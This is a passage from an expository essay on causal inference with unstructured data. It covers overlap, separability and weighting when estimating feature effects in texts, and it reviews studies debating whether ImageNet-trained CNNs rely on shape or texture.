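One assumption is that setting the target feature leaves the distribution of the remaining features unchanged. Whether this holds depends on the editing procedure used to carry out $do(t=1)$, as well as on the features themselves. Replacing a cat photograph with an elephant photograph sets the texture to elephant skin, and so does painting wrinkles inside the cat's outline, but only the painting leaves the shape unchanged.

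The first half should require that *no value* of $r$ determines $t$. This is stronger than requiring that the target feature not be a function of the remaining ones. In the two-pixel image, the number of dark pixels doesn't determine whether the left one is dark if the number is 1, but it does if the number is 2, and the first half has to exclude this case too.

Overlap then follows. If some value of $r$ had $P(t=1 \mid r) = 0$, every input with that value would lack the target feature, so the value would settle $t$. The same goes for a probability of 1. Since each value of $r$ occurs both with and without the target feature, every combination is possible:

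$$\text{supp}(t, r) = \text{supp}(t) \times \text{supp}(r),$$

where the support, $\text{supp}$, is the set of values that can occur. This is *independence of support*. Imai and Nakamura credit Wang and Jordan (2024) with showing that it follows from disentanglement. It is much weaker than statistical independence, because a combination only has to occur, however rarely.

"Can occur" refers here to the inputs in the study, whereas Woodward's independent fixability considers every possible array of pixels. A set of natural photographs of cats and elephants therefore fails the first half, but adding a cat with elephant skin and an elephant with cat fur makes the set satisfy it.

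### Ties by definition, causation and correlation

Adding inputs doesn't help when features are tied by definition, as sentiment and the number of praising words can be. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, recommend moving such features from $r$ into the target. For example, nobody can change a passage's ideological orientation without changing its rhetoric, framing and content, so these changes belong to the intervention. The researcher then learns their combined effect. A Persian cat's fur and the fringe of its outline would likewise have to go into one target.

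It must also be assumed that the remaining features stay fixed, because changing one feature can cause another to change. Some young people have grey hair and some old people don't, so all four combinations of age and hair colour occur. But making a person older may turn their hair grey, in which case hair colour doesn't stay fixed.

Imai and Nakamura give a similar example from grammar. The target feature is the title "Mr." and the remaining feature is a male pronoun. All four combinations appear in their sentences, including "Mr. Lee met with the team", which has the title without the pronoun, and "Mrs. Li met him", which has the pronoun without the title. Yet changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" also requires changing "her" to "his". "Mr. Park loves her children" is grammatical, but "her" now refers to someone else, so the edit has changed the meaning instead of the pronoun.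 Full support, though necessary for separability, therefore doesn't guarantee it.

In longer texts, earlier sentences can influence later ones. Nakamura and Imai study short arguments about whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong, in which a sentence about earlier American commitments may come early or late. They require only that an editor could add or remove this content without changing the other features *of the same sentence*. Later sentences may change as a result, and those changes count towards the effect.

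Correlation alone doesn't violate either half. In another set of sentences from Imai and Nakamura, two thirds of those that mention a lawyer or doctor contain a male pronoun, compared with one third of the others. Yet swapping "he" for "she" doesn't change any of the professions. But a stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions to learn from.

### A cell with twenty letters

Suppose the charity has 1,000 letters, with the same average scores as before but very few letters that are optimistic and cold.

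| Letters | Number | Average score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimistic, with positive emotion | 400 | 7 | 1.25 |
| optimistic, without it | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| not optimistic, with positive emotion | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| not optimistic, without it | 480 | 5 | 1.04 |

The raw averages are about 6.8 for optimistic letters and 5.5 for the others, a difference of +1.2. To estimate the isolated effect, Lin and colleagues weight each letter by $1/P(t \mid r)$, using its own value of $t$. Only 20 of the 500 cold letters are optimistic, so each of those gets a weight of 500/20 = 25. The weighted averages are

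$$\frac{400 \times 1.25 \times 7 + 20 \times 25 \times 2}{1000} = 4.5$$

for optimistic letters and, by the same calculation, 6.5 for the others. The difference is −2, the correct isolated effect.

The estimate is correct but sensitive to individual scores. If one reader gives an optimistic, cold letter 10 more points, the estimate rises by 0.25, compared with 0.0125 for an optimistic letter with positive emotion. If there were only one optimistic, cold letter, its weight would be 500, and one reader's mood could change the estimate by several points.

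If the cell is empty, the weight is 500/0, which is undefined. Some programs skip the empty cell and rescale the other weights. The optimistic average is then 7, from letters with positive emotion alone, and the estimated effect is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. A researcher could instead exclude the cold letters and report the effect in letters with positive emotion, which is 7 − 8 = −1. This is the isolated effect among optimistic letters, since all of them now contain positive emotion. It is valid, but the charity can't learn from it what optimism would do to a cold letter.

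### Filling the cell

A language model could supply the missing letters by writing a version of each of the 500 cold letters with optimism added. Half of the cold letters would then be optimistic, each cold letter would have a weight of 2, and overlap would be as good as possible.

The new letters belong in that cell only if they are still cold. Suppose the model also adds positive emotion to a fifth of them. Their average score is then $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 7 = 3$ instead of 2. The estimated effect of optimism in cold letters becomes −2 instead of −3, and the overall estimate becomes −1.5 instead of −2. The researcher can't detect this error from the table, having labelled the new letters "without positive emotion" because the originals had none.

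Such mistakes are likely, because a language model learns which words and ideas go together in real texts. Imai and Nakamura point out that an instruction to change one concept may change correlated concepts too. Someone who tests a fixed classifier on pairs of edited images is in the same position as the charity. Overlap between the labels is perfect by design, and the conclusion depends entirely on whether the two images in each pair share all their other features.

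### Describing the rest of the text

A researcher can also measure the other features and adjust for any differences, rather than assume the edit left them unchanged. Nobody can list them all, so researchers often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. An embedding that captures nearly everything also determines the target feature, just as the whole text does. Overlap then fails, because no two texts can have the same embedding but differ in the target feature. A crude summary, such as the letter's length and topic, avoids this problem but omits positive emotion, so the researcher can't adjust for differences in it.

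Neubrander and colleagues prove how quickly a rich description destroys overlap. Let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate that any program could achieve in predicting the target feature from the description $b$. For any margin $\alpha$ below one half,

$$P(\alpha \leq P(t=1 \mid b) \leq 1-\alpha) \leq R_b / \alpha.$$

If a program can predict optimism with 1% error, then at most 10% of the letters have a probability of optimism between 0.1 and 0.9. This is because even the best program errs on at least a tenth of the letters in that range, and those errors can make up at most 1% of all letters.

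Lin and colleagues measure both sides of the trade-off. Let $g$ predict the response from the target feature and a short description $r_s$, and let $\gamma$ be the weight calculated from that description. Their measures are

$$\sigma^2 = E[(Y - g(t, r_s))^2], \qquad \nu^2 = E[\gamma^2].$$

*Fidelity*, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error in predicting the response, and the overlap measure $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. Smaller is better for both. The bias from whatever the description leaves out is at most

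$$\sigma \, \nu \, C_Y C_D,$$

where the researcher chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to express how much the omitted features might add to the prediction of the response and to the weights.

For the 1,000 letters, $\nu^2$ is about 16.1, of which the twenty optimistic, cold letters contribute 12.5. If the scores within each cell have a variance of 4, $\sigma\nu$ is about 8, so the estimate of −2 keeps its sign as long as $C_Y C_D$ is below 0.25. Lin and colleagues call this threshold the *robustness value*. It would be 0.4 if 100 of the 500 cold letters were optimistic. A fixed classifier's output contains no noise, so if $g$ is the best possible prediction from the description, omitted features account for all of the remaining error and $C_Y$ is known to be 1, its largest value.

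In a test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues simulated helpfulness votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effects. As they expanded the description from two of the other categories to nine, fidelity improved, overlap worsened and the estimates moved closer to the truth. They also tested a dozen or so descriptions of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, comparing the estimates with the result of a clinical trial. This test was less clear, because every confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. One embedding had a far larger $\nu^2$ than the rest, but two others of the same length did not, so length alone doesn't determine overlap. Some estimates of $\nu^2$ were negative, though an average of squares can't be, so the measure can be unreliable in noisy data.

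Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption because no description of the remaining text is exhaustive. This reason is not very reassuring, since whatever the description omits can also bias the estimate. Ideally, the description would omit only the target feature.

### Removing the target from the description

When particular words express a feature, Neubrander and colleagues delete or mask those words before computing the description. Readers still see "I loved this book", but the researcher's description comes from "I [blank] this book". In simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5, the predicted probability of the target feature was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 99.98% of documents with the full description, and for 1.7% with masking. The bias with masking was about 0.01, compared with 0.11 for the raw difference in averages.

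Another standard method erases every linear trace of a feature from a description. When tested, it fixed overlap completely but returned the raw difference, with the bias still in it. Positive emotion also predicts optimism, so erasing everything that predicts optimism erases positive emotion, which we needed to adjust for. Masking avoids this only if the words that define the target don't also carry other information we need. If the target is a review's sentiment, we can mask "loved", but masking "leaks" would also hide that the product is probably a kettle.

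Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, subtract the target feature from the embedding instead. They first produce texts with more or less of a feature by turning one component of a language model's internal activity up or down while it writes. They made 607,500 texts this way and compared those in which the feature was strongest with those in which it was weakest. The embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text was in. To *residualise* an embedding, they predict each of its numbers $x_j$ from the group and keep the difference:

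$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \hat{x}_j.$$

A simpler version drops the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Both versions made the groups harder to tell apart.

Feldman and colleagues prove that adjusting for the residualised embedding leaves a bias of at most $2L\delta$. Here $\delta$ is how far apart the groups' other features can remain among texts with the same residualised embedding, and $L$ is how much the average response can change per unit of that distance. The proof also requires both groups to occur at every value of the residualised embedding. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, residualising greatly reduced both the bias and the typical error compared with using the full embedding. But they generated the simulated responses from the residualised embeddings, rather than from the text that real readers respond to, so the method was adjusting for the quantities that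 determined the responses.

The method can fail on the charity's letters. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 for positive emotion and 0 for its absence, which averages 0.95 in optimistic letters and 0.17 in the others. Subtracting each group's average gives the number a mean of zero in both groups, so a linear adjustment has no difference to correct and returns the raw +1.2 instead of −2. Feldman and colleagues use more flexible predictions for part of their calculation, and Neubrander and colleagues didn't test their method, so this example doesn't show that the method fails in general. It does show that the method assumes the subtraction removes only optimism from the description. If making a text more optimistic also makes it warmer, the subtraction can also remove the warmth from the description but not from the text. In that case $\delta$ is large and the bound offers little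 protection.

### Learning what to adjust for

Imai and Nakamura have a language model write or repeat each text and record its internal state, which contains everything needed to produce the text. Because that state also determines the target feature, they can't adjust for the state directly. Instead, they train a network to compress it into a shorter description that predicts readers' responses both with and without the target feature. They predict the target feature from this description only after the network is trained, so the training never rewards the network for encoding that feature.

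They tested this on 4,000 generated biographies of imaginary politicians with simulated ratings. The target feature was the presence of "military", "veteran" or "army", and the remaining features were a topic and the sentiment. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 88% to 95% of the runs, depending on the setting. Then they chose a target topic and a remaining topic that shared words such as "college" and "senator", so that separability probably failed. The intervals never contained the true effect in this case, and the bias was larger than from simply comparing averages, so adjustment can make estimates worse when the features aren't separable.

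Predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 are often a warning sign that the adjustment has failed. When Imai and Nakamura applied two older methods to the real candidate ratings, all 5,291 predicted probabilities of a military background were below 0.01 or above 0.99. One method estimated that a military background lowers a candidate's rating by 4 points out of 100, and the other that it raises the rating by 46. Their own method estimated a rise of 5 points. But one of the older methods also did badly in a simulation where its predicted probabilities varied widely, so moderate probabilities don't prove that the adjustment worked.

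*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) applies the same approach to photographs. The target feature is whether a protest takes place at night, and the outcome is how violent the photograph looks to people. Night-time photographs more often show fire, smoke and police. Adjusting for other features cut the apparent effect of night by more than half. The effect was expected to shrink, but nobody knows its true size, and the analysis assumes that one could change night to day in a photograph without changing how prominent the flames are.

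The size of the network also affects the estimate. In a simulation with a true effect of 1, a network of suitable size had an average absolute error of 1.7, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96.5% of the time. An oversized network had an error of 3.3, and its intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time, because it could retain information about the target feature that was unrelated to the response.

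### Shifting a feature instead of setting it

Wibisono and Wang use a less demanding intervention. They make formal descriptions more common among existing course descriptions that have the same remaining features and belong to comparable courses, rather than setting a description to "formal". This requires no new text, but each combination of course and remaining features must still occur with both more and less formal wording.

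Keeping all the other features the same would require a separate list for each target, since the list for formality would include directness and vice versa. Researchers therefore often keep only the content the same. This gives the effect of formality if, among descriptions of comparable courses with the same content, formality is unrelated to length, directness and every other property they let vary.

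Suppose instead that formal descriptions of the same course content average 60 words and informal ones 30. Making formal descriptions more common then makes long ones more common too. Wibisono and Wang call this a "bundled policy". Its effect is still well defined, and a university may want to know it if its instructors write longer descriptions whenever someone asks them to be formal. An instructor who wants to sound formal in 30 words needs a different comparison.

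## Can texture be changed without changing shape?

The cat in elephant skin comes from an experiment on *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), image classifiers that apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Researchers tested how these networks recognise objects after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concluded in 2018 that they rely on texture. In 2025 another group edited images differently and concluded that the networks rely on shape. In July 2026 results from a further set of edits again suggested texture. Much of the disagreement comes from how each edit affected the feature it was meant to leave unchanged.

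### How the cat got its elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, wanted to decide between two accounts of how these networks recognise objects. The usual account is that a network combines edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects. The other is that it mainly recognises local surface patterns. Some evidence already supported the second account. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet class, out of 1,000, among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

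Geirhos and colleagues began with edits that remove texture altogether. They turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, into black silhouettes and line drawings. Four CNNs did much worse than people on both. But networks trained on photographs tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture, a problem called *domain shift*, so these results didn't show that the networks ignore shape. They therefore based their main test on cue-conflict images, which look more like natural ones.

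They made these with *style transfer*, which combines an object photograph with a texture photograph. Both pass through a network that can already recognise objects. Let $F_{ip}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $p$ in one of its layers. The program also computes a *Gram matrix*,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp},$$

which is large if filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly in the same places. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the responses $F$ resemble those for the cat and the Gram matrix $G$ resembles the one for the elephant skin. Because $G$ adds up all the positions, it records which patterns occur together but not where. This makes it a reasonable summary of texture. It also means that nothing confines the elephant skin to the cat, so wrinkles cover the background too.

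Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and left out the pairings of a category with itself when they computed the results. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, the network that most later studies used, scored 22.1%. ResNet-50 gave the image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

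This type of network doesn't have to rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

### Texture in the background

Background texture, such as the wrinkles around the cat, strongly affected measured shape bias. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took the original cue-conflict images and painted everything outside the object white. Without any change to the network, the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%. It rose to 88% when they also shrank the object to half its size.

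They attribute this to how much of each feature is in the picture. Halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. In a separate experiment with simple coloured, textured and geometric figures, a smaller CNN favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, and had no clear preference between types of feature when the pixel counts were similar.

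This is strong evidence that the 22% figure reflects the images as well as the network. But 66% isn't the network's true shape bias either. Painting the background white removes texture but also strengthens shape by making the outline stand out. Shrinking the object makes the wrinkles finer as well as fewer, and at half size the share of images that the network classified by either shape or texture fell from 66% to 57%.

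In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background of their images. They tested whether each network treated an image as more similar to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. Every network they tested chose shape more often as the background faded. An ordinary ResNet-50 favoured shape only slightly, even against pure white, while a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images chose shape nearly 100% of the time. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training.

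Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar test as a control, cutting object silhouettes out of texture photographs and leaving the background white. The CNNs showed a weaker texture bias on these images, but Geirhos and colleagues gave the results less weight because texture and shape seemed harder to tell apart.

### Weakening one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran their test. The texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may be a response to those instead. Texture fills the whole frame, while the shape occupies only part of it. The human participants answered by clicking on small icons of the 16 categories, which show outlines and may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

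The objection about icons is probably the least serious. In another version of the experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and report the texture, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that shape is hard to ignore, though the icons were present in that version too.

Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between two features. When texture and shape conflict, a network may follow texture because it is conspicuous, yet not need it to recognise an ordinary photograph. They propose *feature suppression*, which means weakening one feature of an ordinary image and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

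They weakened texture with a *bilateral filter*, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels, giving more weight to those of similar colour. Fur blurs into a smooth patch, but the boundary between a dark cat and a pale wall stays sharp because the colours on either side differ too much to mix. They weakened shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a paw, which they call local shape. They weakened colour by converting images to grey.

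Several networks and 20 people classified 800 images from the same 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and this time chose from an alphabetical list of names. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

| | Texture weakened | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
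| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with weakened texture but only 28% on images with weakened local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which one would expect to recognise by their patterns.

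The rule for scoring answers slightly exaggerated the fall. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%, and shuffling can lower that probability without changing the network's first choice. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the first choice whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50's figure rose from 28% to 36% for local shape and from 80% to 84% for texture.

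### What the suppression edits also changed

Burgert and colleagues measured the side effects of their edits, so readers can check how well each edit kept to its target. Their texture score averages the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image made up of fine detail. Their shape score averages two measures of how closely the edges match those of the original, position by position. An unedited image scores 1 on both. The edits that shuffle and rotate pieces of the image use a 6 by 6 grid.

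| Edit | Target | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | texture | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | texture | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | texture | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | texture | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means | texture | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled pieces | shape | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Pieces rotated in place | shape | 1.00 | 0.29 |

All of the smoothing methods changed shape as well as texture, and the ones that removed the most texture damaged shape the most. The bilateral filter was a sensible compromise, but it left about half of the texture score, whereas shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape score. The test therefore compared mild texture removal with strong shape removal.

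We can make a crude correction for the different doses by assuming that accuracy loss is proportional to the share of the score removed. The filter removed 48% of the texture score and lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 points, which scales to 43 points for a full dose. Shuffling removed 82% of the shape score and lowered accuracy by 72 points, which scales to 88. By this estimate, local shape still matters about twice as much as texture. But the estimate also assumes that removing half the texture score is comparable to removing half the shape score, and nothing about the two scores justifies that.

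The perfect texture score for shuffling is also less reassuring than it looks. Burgert and colleagues divide the fine detail in the edited image by that in the original and cap the result at 1:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{fine detail after the edit}}{\text{fine detail before it}}\right).$$

An edit that *adds* fine detail therefore gets the same texture score as one that leaves the detail unchanged. Cutting an image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces produces ten straight seams, where a piece of sky may meet a piece of fur. These seams are new edges that belong to no object, and the texture score can't register them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such block-like patterns may themselves affect a network.

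Shuffling can damage large textures too. In an image 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels across, so the cuts may split a zebra's stripes or a giraffe's patches. The texture score uses windows only 11 pixels wide, so it would not detect this damage.

Despite these problems, the result counts against the view that a CNN only counts small surface patterns. Shuffling leaves nearly all such patterns intact inside the pieces, so a network that relied only on them should have performed well. The fall to 28% means the standard ResNet-50 either uses structure larger than the pieces or is badly disturbed by the seams. A control with seams but no shuffling, such as thin lines drawn along the grid, would help distinguish these explanations.

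### Features that people can recognise

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether both features were recognisable in the cue-conflict images by asking 22 people to name each image's shape category and texture category. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

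The human shape bias of 95.9% may partly reflect textures that people couldn't recognize. Someone who can't tell that a pattern came from a photograph of many bottles has no reason to answer "bottle" and is left with the shape. Some of the shapes were just as hard to see. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that disappears under elephant skin and a bear under clocks. No style transfer setting guarantees equal amounts of shape and texture.

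They also found leakage between the features when they compared how well networks recognised each category in cue-conflict images with how well the networks recognised it in silhouettes and line drawings. Success with the "shape" of a cue-conflict image correlated with success on line drawings but not on silhouettes, so style transfer seems to preserve local edges better than overall form. Success with the "texture" also correlated with success on the pure shape images, which it shouldn't if style transfer removed all shape from the texture.

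Restricting the permitted answers can also distort the results. Suppose a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If rabbits aren't among the test categories, the researchers record "cat" and credit the network with recognising a shape it had ranked second. With all labels allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. With restricted labels, the averages were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%. Removing the restriction makes the preference for texture look stronger, so the restriction can't explain why Geirhos and colleagues found one.

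The ratio also hides how often a network recognises anything. One that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore measure each feature separately, using the position $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's ranking for image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct first guess contributes 1, a correct second guess 1/2, and a correct label in hundredth place 1/100.

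The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. Its shape images show an object's contours in white on black, after the inside of the object has been blurred. Its texture images are mosaics of rearranged patches cut from inside an object, away from its boundary. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while CNNs recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

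The REFINED-BIAS images are much clearer, but none of them changes one feature of an object while leaving the other alone. The shapes come from ten categories that people recognise by form, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten others that people recognise by surface, such as strawberries. A score of 0.49 therefore means that ResNet-50 does about as well with drawings from the first ten categories as with mosaics from the second ten. Harder textures would change the score. The drawings are also white contours on black, similar to the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues set aside because of domain shift. The CNNs' 46% shows that the problem is smaller for these categories, but the CNNs may still be losing accuracy because the pictures are unfamiliar.

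Kim and colleagues tested REFINED-BIAS on ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods, four of which they predicted would increase the preference for shape. The benchmark showed an increase for all four, while the cue-conflict images showed one for only two. This is useful evidence for the benchmark if the predictions were right, but the predictions rest on the same intuitions about shape and texture as the benchmark.

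### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) address the problem of comparing edits of unequal strength in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although the object is as easy to recognise as before. The scores can confirm that an edit affected its target, but not that two edits removed equal amounts of useful information.

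They propose a common scale based on how well the categories can still be told apart. They describe each image by a long list of numbers, using standard formulas that record the detail at several scales in different regions. They then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories of unedited images. For a set of images under condition $c$, let $S_B$ be the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread of individual images around their own category's average:

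$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the description of image $i$, $\mu_k$ the average for category $k$, $n_k$ the number of images in it, and $\mu$ the overall average. The *Semantic Degradation Index* is the proportion of separability that an edit removes:

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

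(The full formula adds a tiny constant to $S_W$ to avoid dividing by zero.) At the same SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy when Jiang and colleagues weakened texture than when they weakened shape. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least for the edits they used.

That qualification matters because they changed the edits as well as the scale. They replaced shuffling with *grid distortion*, which warps the picture as if it were printed on stretched rubber. This avoids seams, but it bends contours, whereas shuffling cuts them. To reduce texture, they used Gaussian blur, which softens boundaries as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues measured both filters and found that Gaussian blur removed more texture than the bilateral filter and also did more damage to shape.

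The new edits explain much of the reversal even without matching. At one representative setting of each edit, with no adjustment for SDI, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. Isolating the effect of matching would require placing the bilateral filter and the shuffled pieces on the SDI scale too.

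SDI has its own weaknesses. It combines different kinds of damage into one number, so two edits with the same SDI may not have the same effect. Suppose one measurement separates two equally common categories, with averages of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1 within each, so that $J = 4$. An edit that moves the averages to 1 and −1 reduces $J$ to 1, and so does an edit that leaves the averages alone and raises the variance to 4. Both edits have an SDI of 0.75, but a classifier might still work after one and not the other.

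The descriptions also record where details lie. Bending a picture moves its details, which may lower the measured separability a lot while affecting a CNN very little, since a CNN applies the same filters everywhere. If so, a distortion with the same SDI as a blur is the gentler edit, and the comparison is biased towards the conclusion that texture matters more. Jiang and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with three other measures of separability, and they say their conclusions depend on the chosen descriptions. A check with descriptions that ignore position would address this worry.

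### Preference and reliance

Jiang and colleagues distinguish *cue preference* from *feature reliance*. Cue preference is which feature determines a classifier's answer when two features conflict, and feature reliance is how much the classifier needs a feature to recognise ordinary images. A classifier can prefer one feature but rely more on the other, so experiments measuring the two can give opposite results even if neither contains an error.

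Suppose 100 photographs all show a clear shape, but only 40 show a clear texture. A classifier uses texture whenever it is clear, and shape otherwise. Cue-conflict images all have a conspicuous texture, so the classifier always labels them by texture, and its shape bias is 0%. If we remove the texture from the photographs, it uses shape and still gets all 100 right. If we remove the shape instead, it gets only 40 right. So the classifier uses texture when the two cues conflict, but its accuracy on these photographs depends on shape.

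This could reconcile the findings of Geirhos and colleagues with those of Burgert and colleagues. It also fits *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which found that CNNs encode a good deal of shape information even though they tend to classify by texture when the two conflict. A network could fall back on that information when texture is missing.

But some differences in results come from the edits, not from the distinction between preference and reliance. Wolff and Wolff got 21% and 66% from the same kind of network, though both figures measure preference. Burgert and colleagues disagree with Jiang and colleagues, though both groups measured reliance.

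The two suppression studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 83.2% with weakened global shape. Seven of the eight CNNs lost more accuracy from weakened texture than from weakened global shape. Only weakening local shape did far more damage than weakening texture. Grid distortion changes the overall geometry but leaves many small contours recognisable, so it's arguably closer to their edit for global shape. If so, both studies suggest that CNNs depend somewhat more on texture than on overall form, and they differ over whether small pieces of contour count as shape.

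Kayyam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. The accompanying conference paper, *Position*, attributes much of the dispute to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. Kayyam trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either shape or texture alone. The CNN followed texture when the two conflicted and did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so it both preferred texture and relied on it more.

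The images may partly explain the agreement. To remove shape, Kayyam covered the entire picture with stripes or dots, since any smaller patch would have had an outline. The texture-only images therefore contained much more texture than the network's training images, the imbalance that Wolff and Wolff identified. Kayyam also argues that the texture bias is built into the architecture of CNNs and that better data won't remove it. That is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 networks that classified images by shape 81% or nearly 100% of the time after different training, although Kayyam holds that such training changes the behaviour but not its cause.

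### Who owns the fine contours

The studies also define the two features differently.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline | a region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it |
| Burgert and colleagues | spatial arrangement and contours, both of the whole object and of its parts | repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail |
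| Kim and colleagues | geometric structure that doesn't repeat | a pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes |

The definitions agree that a cat's outline and the line of its mouth are shape, and that its short fur is texture. They differ when a contour is small or repeated. Geirhos and colleagues treat a crowd of bottles as a texture, although a single bottle has a shape, and they used such crowds as the texture for man-made objects. But each bottle in the crowd still has its own outline, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising one of those outlines, and the cue-conflict test would count this as a preference for texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that reliance on local shape may account for much of the original result.

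The keys of a keyboard are texture according to Kim and colleagues because they repeat, but they're also parts with contours, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape. A network that recognises keyboards by their keys would therefore count as relying on texture under the first definition and on shape under the second.

The ragged edge of a Persian cat is even harder to classify. Geirhos and colleagues would call it shape because it's part of the outline. It's both a contour and fine surface detail by Burgert and colleagues' definitions. It may be left out of REFINED-BIAS altogether, because the texture patches come from well inside the object and blurring removes fine detail before the contours are drawn. A network that recognised Persian cats by this edge would then get no credit for using either shape or texture.

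Shading causes a similar problem inside the object's outline. Baker, Cutler and colleagues note in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that internal contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, while many tests have covered only the outline. The gradual darkening along a cat's flank shows that its body is round. If we replace the fur with a flat image of elephant skin, the darkening disappears and the cat no longer looks round.

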